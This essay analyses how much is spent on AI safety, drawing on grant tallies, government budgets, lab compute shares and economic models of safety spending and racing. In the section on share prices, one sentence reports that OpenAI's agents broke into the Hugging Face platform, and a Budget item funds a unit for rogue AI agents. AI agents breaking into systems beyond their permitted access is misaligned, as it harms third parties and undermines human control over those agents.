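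Pledges can be far larger than payments. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, pledged $25 billion in October 2025 for health and "AI resilience", which includes making models safer. In 2024, according to Observer (2026), it paid out $7.6 million. By late September 2026 it had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. An estimate of its spending therefore depends heavily on which figure is used, and none of these figures is for AI safety alone.

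Finally, the same grant can appear in the accounts of both the funder and the recipient. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments from backers including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These three funders also report their own totals, so an estimate should add up the amounts reported by either funders or recipients, but not both.

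### Philanthropic grants

The most detailed public tally is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, describes many of the numbers as best guesses. The bulletin's rows add up to $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
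| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million | Its stated plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A guess; it was finalising over $130 million of grants in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target from hiring materials it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The most it plans to give |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | A target in a job advertisement |
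| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Grants recommended in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Private communication |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million | Mixed |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million | |

The first column mostly records grants already made, and the second mostly records what funders hope to give. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare. Astralis has no entry for 2025, but it gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months, so part of its apparent growth comes from missing data.

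Double counting has little effect on the 2026 total. BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, makes grants partly with Coefficient's money. Dustin Moskovitz, a main donor to Coefficient, is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants and about $5 million of Lightcone's first round. Even if these and the other known overlaps were all double counts, removing them would lower the total by about $50 million, or less than 3%.

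Revisions to these estimates matter more. The summer version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) put Longview at about $350 million by doubling half a year's growth in its published total. By November the estimate was $200 million. Higher estimates for other funders offset the cut, so the combined total hardly changed and looked more reliable than the estimates behind it. Even figures for past years change. Over two weeks in September, the 2025 grants listed for one of Coefficient's funds fell from $97 million to $85 million.

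*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), puts the funder's commitments to technical safety, security and building the field at $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and a projected $1 billion or more for 2026. Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two Coefficient funds, which cover a somewhat different set of grants.

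These are commitments, and recipients often spend them over several years. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If recipients spent half of each year's grants in the same year and half in the next, spending in 2026 would be about $1.2 billion instead of $1.85 billion. If funders then committed no more in 2027 than in 2026, spending would still rise by about 50%, because recipients would be spending the rest of their 2026 grants, and a forecaster tracking spending would notice a year late that grants had stopped growing.

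The longer record is uneven. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025 before its jump to $64 million. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 and only $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. The grants in Manifund's database of AI safety funding, which goes back to 2007, total about $3.5 billion. The sum expected for 2026 is more than half of that, although the two sources don't cover exactly the same grants.

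### Government money

The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models and funds research, has a budget of £66 million a year (about $90 million) and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, so its resources exceed its budget.

The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million. Added to the institute's current budget of £66 million a year, this would give it £186 million if the new money covers one year, or £106 million a year if it covers three.

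The amount of AI safety spending in the same Budget depends heavily on the definition used. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £165 million for protection against biological threats linked to AI, £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, and £154 million for cyber defence. A narrow count of the new money would include only the institute's £120 million. Adding the other three items brings the total to £479 million, about four times as much, though much of the cyber defence would be useful even if AI posed no new danger.

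The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems behave as people intend. It had £27 million available by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund among the other backers. Both are already in the funder table, so adding the whole £27 million would count part of it twice. The £27 million is also a single sum rather than a yearly budget.

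Other governments contribute smaller or less visible sums. Australia's AI Safety Institute also backs the Alignment Project. In the United States, the federal research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, a programme that offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI. The British figures are therefore a minimum for public spending, probably well below the total.

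### What companies reveal

Headcounts are a rough guide to company spending. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety at the leading AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 400 people, each costing $1 million a year in pay and overheads, the companies spend $400 million a year on safety staff. The headcount and the cost per person are both guesses, and the total excludes computing power.

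The most useful figure comes from Anthropic, whose *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the division of its computing power as one of three measures it wants the public to be able to follow. In the week of 13–20 July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, such as alignment, interpretability (studying how models work inside) and evaluations. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI agents. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic classed work as capability research if it advanced safety and capability equally, which makes the figures conservative. Anthropic also warns that some safety research depends more on people than on chips (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

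Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and Epoch AI estimates nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. If the fourth quarter is similar, the year's total will be about $29 billion. Some of that pays for serving customers, and Anthropic doesn't publish the split. If research takes between a third and two-thirds of the total, 6% of the research part is roughly $0.6–1.2 billion.

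This estimate assumes that one week's percentage held for a full year, but it suggests that a single company may spend about as much on computing power for safety as Coefficient, the largest philanthropic funder, gives away. An estimate of safety spending that excludes the companies could therefore miss half the total or more.

### Extrapolating from two points

Manifund's totals for 2025 and 2026 imply growth of about 3.3-fold in a year. Extending that rate gives $6 billion in 2027, $20 billion in 2028 and more than $200 billion in 2030.

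Any two points lie exactly on a line, so they leave no scatter from which to judge the error. Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors needs at least four yearly changes when the noise is unknown, and here there is one. The second point is itself largely a forecast. Small changes in what it includes have large effects two years later:

| Rows included | 2025 | 2026 | Growth | Projected for 2028 |
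|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, as published | $566 million | $1,852 million | 3.3-fold | $20 billion |
| Coefficient's own figure for 2025 | $508 million | $1,852 million | 3.6-fold | $25 billion |
| Without the OpenAI Foundation | $566 million | $1,602 million | 2.8-fold | $13 billion |
| Without funders that have no 2025 figure | $566 million | $1,742 million | 3.1-fold | $16 billion |
| Without Coefficient | $157 million | $852 million | 5.4-fold | $25 billion |

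The last row makes no sense as a forecast. In it, the smaller funders alone give $25 billion in 2028, while in the first row all the funders together, including Coefficient, give only $20 billion. The smaller funders' giving grew faster from a low base, and extrapolating it separately compounds that fast growth without the largest funder's slower growth to offset it.

The timing of grants also adds noise to the growth rate. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026. If those grants had been delayed until 2027, the 2026 growth rate would have been 2.6-fold instead of 3.3-fold, even if no funder's intentions had changed.

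The projection also depends on funders supplying the money. Coefficient accounts for 54% of the 2026 total, and to keep that share in 2028 it would have to commit nearly $11 billion to AI safety. In 2025 it directed a little over $1 billion across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare.

### A projection funder by funder

Because there are so few donors, a forecaster can consider what each one is likely to do. The ranges below are judgements based on the donors' records and stated plans.

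| Funder | 2026 | 2027, low | 2027, high | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion | No growth, or a repeat of the 2026 rise |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0.25 billion | $0.13 billion | $1.0 billion | Only the grants it was finalising in June, or half its $25 billion pledge spread over about 12 years |
| Longview Philanthropy | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion | Half or double its 2026 target |
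| Astralis Foundation | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | Its own goal for 2027 |
| All others | $0.3 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion | A fall of a third, or a doubling |
| Total | $1.85 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | |

Even if every funder reached its high figure, the total would be a quarter below the $6 billion from the two-point line. A wide range is appropriate because funders' plans often miss, though they are better evidence than a line through two points. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its 2026 main round to distribute $14–28 million but recommended $63 million. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but that money seems never to have materialised.

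This method misses donors who haven't started giving yet. Funders with zero or no figure for 2025 account for $416 million of the 2026 total, more than a fifth. A forecaster in late 2025 could have predicted every known donor's giving correctly and still fallen well short of the total. Coefficient expects a wave of new philanthropic money but says it is unclear how much will arrive, or when. Adding a separate line for new donors, perhaps a fifth of the total again, would raise the range to roughly $1.9–5.6 billion. Spending in 2028 also depends more on whether the particular causes of the 2026 rise last than on any growth rate.

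### How many capability dollars for each safety dollar?

Comparisons of safety spending with capability spending depend heavily on what each side includes. For 2026, a narrow count of safety spending might include only philanthropic grants and the British institute's regular budget. A broad count would add the companies' own safety work, the new British funding and commercial safety firms. The market-research report *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (New Market Pitch, 2026) puts venture investment in such firms at $369 million in 2024 and $626 million in 2025.

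| Safety spending, 2026 | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants | $1.85 billion | $1.85 billion |
| AI Security Institute, regular budget | $0.09 billion | $0.09 billion |
| New British Budget money, all counted in one year | – | $0.64 billion |
| Anthropic's computing power for safety | – | $0.9 billion |
| The same for all other developers, assumed equal to Anthropic's | – | $0.9 billion |
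| Safety staff at AI companies | – | $0.4 billion |
| Venture investment, at its 2025 level | – | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $1.9 billion | $5.4 billion |

A broad count of capability spending could use the $730 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026, but much of the equipment this buys has little to do with building more capable models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all the top developers together, including the laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. A narrow count could take a quarter of the $730 billion, in line with the share of computing power that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used in 2025, and assume that half of that goes to research and training, which gives about $91 billion.

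| | Narrow safety ($1.9 billion) | Broad safety ($5.4 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow capability ($91 billion) | 47 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Broad capability ($730 billion) | about 380 to 1 | 135 to 1 |

The ratio varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on which spending is counted. The 380 to 1 figure is the easiest to produce because it uses mostly published numbers, but it is probably the least informative. It compares buildings and chips that will last for years, many of them for serving customers, with one year's grants to researchers. The 17 to 1 figure compares more similar things but relies on several guesses.

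Anthropic's own figures avoid most of these problems because both sides of the ratio measure computing power used for research at the same company in the same week. The ratio is about 16 to 1 overall and 7 to 1 for research run by AI. But Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so the ratio across the industry may well be higher.

The trend in the ratio also depends on which spending the ratio includes. Suppose a company devotes 6% of its research computing to safety each year. In one year its spending on research computing grows from $10 billion to $20 billion, while its whole computing bill, including service to customers, grows from $20 billion to $60 billion. Safety spending doubles from $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. The ratio of capability research to safety research stays the same, but safety's share of the whole bill falls from 3% to 2%.

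Philanthropic safety grants grew 3.3-fold in 2026. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies grew less than twofold, from $416 billion to $777 billion according to Vanguard, so the grants rose from 0.14% of that spending to 0.24%. But Anthropic's computing bill, which was $7.33 billion in 2025 according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), grew about fourfold, so the grants fell from 7.7% of that bill to 6.4%.

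## What pushes safety spending up, and what holds it down?

Safety grants more than tripled in 2026 because a few donors chose to give more, and the totals don't show whether those donors will continue. In economists' models, a society buys more safety as it gets richer, as long as one decision-maker acts for everyone, but rivals racing each other may buy less.

### Safety as a luxury

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model a society whose technology makes it both richer and more dangerous. If A is the most it could consume and x is the fraction it actually consumes, then

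C = A · x

and

δ = k · A^α · x^β

Here C is consumption and δ is the hazard rate, the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. The society gives up the remaining fraction, 1 − x, for safety, by spending on it directly or by banning profitable but risky technologies. α measures how quickly technology adds danger, β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces that danger, and k sets the scale.

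A planner chooses x to get the most out of the present and the future together. Once it is worth giving up anything at all, the best choice satisfies

C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v

The left side is the benefit of consuming slightly more, and the right side is the harm from the added risk, where v is the value of civilisation's future. γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value as consumption rises. If γ is 1.5, doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar by almost two-thirds. When γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer, and since v levels off, δ has to fall.

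A poor society values consumption too much to give any up for safety, so its existential risk rises with its technology. Once it is rich, it pays for safety and the risk declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets's idea that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

In their illustration, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. In the long run it falls by 0.4% a year, while potential output grows 2% and consumption only 0.8%. Civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. They chose these numbers to make the mechanism visible, so the date of the peak is not a prediction. But the path of safety spending should worry anyone who extrapolates. It is zero until the turn, and within ten years it takes more than a tenth of potential output. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner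 consider the long run of zeros unrealistic, and a small change to the hazard function removes it.)

The curve does not appear if γ is 1 or less, because the planner then never cuts risk fast enough and catastrophe is eventually certain. It also does not appear if α is at least as large as β, because even spending all the gains from new technology on safety would not offset the danger the technology adds.

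Faster growth often lowers total risk in this model, because society spends less time at each dangerous level. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The argument is weaker when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it, since stopping development would then avoid the risk. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still find that risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero.

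Some evidence suggests that people buy more safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the growing share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. But rising world income explains little of the recent growth in AI safety grants. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year on reducing all existential risks in 2020, a figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner think is much too low for their purposes. Donors expect to give 18 times as much for AI safety alone in 2026, while world output has grown by perhaps 40%. Most of the increase must come from greater concern about AI and from a few people getting very rich.

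### What safety would be worth

The economist Charles Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of their output in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the best share of output to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η · δ · V

where η is the percentage fall in risk for each 1% rise in spending, δ is now the risk of extinction over the coming period, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, which is about 180 years of average consumption. With η at 0.01 and a 1% risk, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

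The full model gives much larger figures because η is higher at the optimum than in this rough calculation. In the baseline case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The baseline ignores future generations, and counting one as large as the present generation raises the best level of spending to 29.5%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share of output to spend on safety averaged 8.1% but varied widely. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, and very large in some of them. It was zero in 33%, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

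Jones's least certain assumption is how well spending reduces risk. He assumes that spending a full year of national output would remove half of the risk that money can remove, and we have no record of AI catastrophes to check this against. Even so, actual spending is far below most of his results. One percent of American output is about $320 billion, roughly 60 times the broad count of worldwide safety spending in 2026.

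But the calculation shows what safety would be worth to everyone, which is a poor guide to what any one payer will spend. A developer that delays a product for safety bears the whole cost, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Jones concludes that without intervention the result is almost certainly inefficient, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

### Rivals who cut corners

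Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, replace the single planner with teams racing to build the first powerful AI. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong.) Each of n teams has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

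Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety slightly, by ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s · e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does one time in n. The costs and benefits balance when

s = μ / (e · n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. Safety improves when μ is large, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

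The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1, so that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information adds danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. A team without this information has to choose a level of safety suited to the average case. Reducing enmity (e) to 0.5 lowers the risk with five teams that lack this information from 60% to 20%.

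There are exceptions. If skill matters enough and teams know only their own capability, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. When both skill and enmity matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

AI developers are closer to the bottom row of the table than the top, since outsiders test new AI systems soon after release and publish the scores. Secrecy wouldn't necessarily be safer in practice, because the table's model leaves out regulators, customers and agreements between rivals, all of which depend on information about what AI systems can do. The safety level in the model also represents a choice about precautions rather than a budget. A company could spend more on safety research every year and still release its systems too early.

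Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the paper, applied this to economic growth in a 2019 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which presented an early version of the growth model. He argued that fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive people to fund dangerous technology however rich they are. This is the most damaging objection to using the growth model as a forecast, because the model's planner has no rivals. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that if developers fix an AI's values before people realise that growth is raising the risk, society may underestimate the danger and never spend money to reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their main result assumes good policy.

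### When better safety invites more risk

People who feel safer often take more risks, a response known as risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to mandatory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, so the equipment had not reduced deaths overall. Later studies have mostly found a much smaller effect, though the mechanism is plausible.

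Even a rational planner behaves this way in the growth model. Suppose that a discovery halves k, making every technology half as dangerous, and that the planner was already giving up much consumption for safety. With the parameters of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, and the value of the future unchanged, the planner raises consumption by about a third, so the hazard rate falls by 13% instead of 50%. Society is better off, but it takes most of the gain as consumption.

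AI companies can use advances in safety research to release models faster. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If a company keeps that promise, research that helps it reach that confidence sooner also lets it release the next model sooner, while the risk from each model stays near the level the company accepts. The research is still valuable, because without it the company would have to wait longer or accept more risk. But forecasters shouldn't assume that doubling safety spending halves the danger, or that it slows capability spending at all.

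### New fortunes from AI shares

The wealth of people who own shares in AI companies is currently the strongest force pushing safety spending up. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said that Anthropic and OpenAI could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both listed their shares. He assumed annual spending of 10% of the $370 billion in charitable assets that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the listings would create.

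The sum is large, though less than a tenth of American giving, which Fortune (2026) puts at a record $617.2 billion in 2025. Fortune also cites a lower Forbes estimate of about $300 billion in new wealth for philanthropy over several years. At the same 10% rate, that would be $30 billion a year.

Berger's forecast is conditional on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and so far only Anthropic has. It listed on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that investors showed less interest than OpenAI expected. The company now wants to raise at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from $30 billion at $1.4 trillion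 or more.

Anthropic's new wealth will also take time to reach charities. Most earlier shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until May 2027, to sell their shares, and the co-founders must wait up to a year. Some shares can be sold sooner, including up to a tenth of each ordinary employee's holding from the first day. The co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, but much of it could not be turned into cash before late 2027, and charities will spend it later still.

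The $40 billion would cover every cause, from vaccines to farm animals, so forecasting AI safety funding also requires estimating safety's share. A 5% share would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than all the safety grants expected in 2026. Coefficient plans to put about half of its 2026 giving into AI safety and security, and the same share of $40 billion would be $20 billion. Donors who made their money at AI companies may care more about AI safety than most donors do, but that is weak evidence for choosing a number within this tenfold range.

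Older fortunes can't sustain the recent growth in safety grants for long, so most of the increase has to come from new donors if grants are to keep growing quickly. Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. Cari Tuna, who funds it with her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, told Stanford PACS that other donors provided over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of that year's total. If the couple still provide four-fifths, they will give $1.6 billion a year. Observer reports that their foundation held about $10 billion, which would last a little over six years at that rate, ignoring investment returns and any money they add.

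### What competition does inside the companies

AI companies' safety research runs on the same chips that serve customers and train new models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI developer that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 45% in serving customers and 5% in safety. Any increase for safety has to come from serving customers, which reduces current revenue, or from capability research, which delays the next model.

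Gan's scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development runs at full speed, a judgement rather than a measurement. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, reduces the chance to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months it takes to reach the scenario's most advanced AI. Early safety work is worth more because the knowledge it produces protects against all later danger. In the growth models, by contrast, safety spending rises later, as society gets richer. The results differ mainly because, in Gan's scenario, the danger ends after a short period and safety progress depends on the share of computing power devoted to it, not the amount. If AI is a short, intense danger, safety spending that rises only with wealth would come far too late.

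A developer in a race has little reason to choose Gan's allocation voluntarily. Voluntary commitments to safety can also be weak. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on keeping superintelligent AI under control. In May 2024, it disbanded the team responsible for that research. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

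The pledge would also have taken up a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power each year, because it covered only what the company had secured by 2023. If OpenAI's total has since tripled every year, as Epoch AI estimates its compute spending has, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total by mid-2026. A forecaster should therefore treat such a pledge as a fixed amount of computing power and count what the company delivers, rather than assume that safety will keep receiving 20% of the total.

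Shareholders are a newer source of pressure. Amodei said on listing day that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure", and its voting rules support that claim. Outside shareholders can't outvote the co-founders, who control 50.1% of the votes, or the trust set up to protect the company's mission, which elects four of its seven directors.

Anthropic's contracts may limit it more than its shareholders do. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. It also held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it can pay for now. But the total commitment equals about 13 years of revenue at the current rate, and a long delay to a new model would make it much harder to meet.

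### Money that the field can't use yet

Absorptive capacity, the amount a field can use well in a given period, limits safety spending even when donors are willing. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* shows how a funder can allow for this limit. Resolution is a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and the grant is the largest Coefficient has made for AI safety. Of the total, $108 million is firm, while the other $52 million, nearly a third, depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. A forecaster who counts the full $160 million is therefore assuming that the hiring will succeed.

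Grantmakers are scarce too. According to an essay on the blog The Counterfactual, the whole field has between 30 and 60, and three people on Coefficient's technical safety team gave away $140 million in 2025. At that rate, about $47 million each, giving away $2 billion a year would take 43 grantmakers, and $20 billion would take about 430. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* also argues that there are too few to give away tens of billions of dollars, though it is a recruitment post for Coefficient, which has reason to stress the shortage. The amount each grantmaker can give away isn't fixed, since approving a large grant takes little more work than approving a small one. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI, date from 2026.

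The Counterfactual argues that research can't absorb billions, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk, and recommends spending the money on media campaigns and politics instead. This underestimates how expensive research can be. Employing 3,000 researchers at $500,000 to $1 million each would cost $1.5–3 billion a year. Renting 50 H100 chips for each of them, at $2 per chip per hour, would add $2.6 billion and take only about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026. Research could therefore absorb several billion dollars a year quite soon.

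It is harder to say whether the safety field could use more money well. Coefficient encourages organisations it trusts to raise salaries and buy more computing power. Higher pay may attract researchers from AI companies, but it also goes to people who would have done the work anyway. If a budget doubles and all the extra money goes to higher salaries for the same staff, safety spending doubles but the amount of research stays the same. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, wrote that his team had roughly tripled both its staff and its grants, and that the quality of the grants had stayed about the same. This is the team's opinion of its own work, and the benefits of research take years to judge, but it suggests that in 2025 the field had not reached the limit of what it could use well.

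### One fall in share prices, two series

When safety money comes from AI shares, high valuations drive both safety and capability spending, because they make the donors rich and let AI companies raise money for chips. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. After its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which relies on Coefficient's grants.

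Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) recounts the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried, the champion of the philanthropic movement behind much of this giving. The movement lost his fortune when his cryptocurrency exchange failed in November 2022, and a fund he had financed for AI safety and other long-term causes closed. Capability spending didn't fall at the same time, because his fortune came from cryptocurrency. A crash in AI shares would reduce both capability spending and safety giving.

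A forecaster who projects the two series separately will therefore misjudge the risks. Suppose that each forecast has a typical error of a factor of 1.65, which is 0.5 on a natural logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, both series fall short of their forecasts 25% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it happens 40% of the time. The typical error in the ratio between the series is

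√(0.5² + 0.5² − 2 · r · 0.5 · 0.5)

where r is the correlation. That is a factor of 2.0 when r is zero and 1.4 when r is 0.8. Separate projections understate the chance that both series disappoint, and overstate the uncertainty about how they compare.

The real correlation between capability and safety spending is unknown and may be lower over short periods than over long ones. Long contracts would keep capability spending up for a while after a crash. Donors can stop making new grants within months, although they would probably honour those they had already promised. Safety spending could therefore fall faster than capability spending just after a crash, even if both eventually fell by the same proportion.

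Large reserves could protect grants from falling valuations. OpenAI's new target valuation is $150 billion below the September minimum, which cuts the paper value of the OpenAI Foundation's quarter share by about $37 billion, roughly 20 times all the safety grants expected in 2026. But the foundation had committed less than 1% of its wealth by late September, and it could lose most of the rest without having to reduce its grants. Valuations would matter much more if donors gave away 10% of their assets a year, as Berger's projection assumes.

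Donors can also weaken the link by selling AI shares early and buying other assets, but Anthropic's co-founders can't sell most of their shares until late 2027. Until then, anyone forecasting safety grants should state what they assume about AI share prices and use the same assumption in any forecast of capability spending they make alongside it.

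## Do people react to danger soon enough to change the trend?

People can respond to a dangerous trend by spending more on safety or by slowing the trend. Anyone who simply extends the trend assumes that people won't slow it. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, the philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016) argued that forecasters make this assumption too often. He used the term "sleepwalk bias" for the error of expecting people to sleepwalk into disaster when people under pressure often find a way to avoid it.

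Schubert lists several predictions of disaster, including Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution. Others warned of environmental disaster, exhausted resources and the Y2K bug, which was expected to make computers that stored years as two digits fail on 1 January 2000. Schubert thought that in most or all of these cases a catastrophe was possible and people prevented it by working hard.

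Schubert gives two main causes. The first is that extending a trend line is easier than working out who will act to change the trend and how. The second is that forecasters confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the forecaster would bet on, while a warning describes what will happen unless someone acts, so a warning that people read as a prediction seems too pessimistic. Forecasters may even have a reason to blur the two, because a high probability of disaster, all things considered, gets more attention than a warning about what happens if nobody acts. Such a warning is easy to ignore because everyone knows that somebody will do something.

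Schubert saw sleepwalk bias as one reason to be less worried about disasters, but he did not conclude that they are unlikely. He allowed that stronger factors in the other direction could make forecasters too optimistic overall. People who study existential risk may also have noticed the bias and overcorrected for it. Optimistic forecasts can be self-defeating too, because they can persuade people that they needn't make an effort.

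### Disasters that didn't happen

Readers of Schubert's post replied with examples of disasters that people had time to prevent but didn't. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the First World War. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, yet many lifeboats left partly empty. Schubert answered that he had not denied that people sleepwalk into disasters. He claims they do it less often than forecasters expect, so a counterexample has to be a case where forecasters expected people to prevent a disaster that then happened.

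One reader suggested collecting a representative sample of warnings and seeing how they turned out, while admitting that this would be hard. Without such a sample, we can easily give human effort too much credit. Suppose experts warn of 100 disasters, 40 of which were never going to happen. People avert 30 of the other 60, and 30 occur. Seventy of the warnings didn't come true, but someone who credits all 70 to human effort would be overestimating it, because people averted only half of the real dangers.

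Y2K is hard to place in such a count because countries that did little repair work also had few serious failures, though they were partly using software that others had repaired. The sample can't be representative for human extinction, because nobody would survive to record a failure.

Schubert later added conditions that make real sleepwalking more likely. The danger may come too fast or be hard to observe. It may be visible but less pressing than voters' other concerns. Conflict may prevent cooperation, each party may leave the work to others, or the problem may be technically harder than it first seemed. Sleepwalking is also more likely when some people gain from delay, a condition Schubert doesn't list. A manufacturer that postpones a ban by two years earns two more years of profit, even if it expects to lose in the end.

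Schubert guessed that forecasters don't distinguish enough between cases that meet these conditions and cases that don't. If so, the same forecaster could be too pessimistic about slow, visible dangers and too optimistic about fast, hidden ones.
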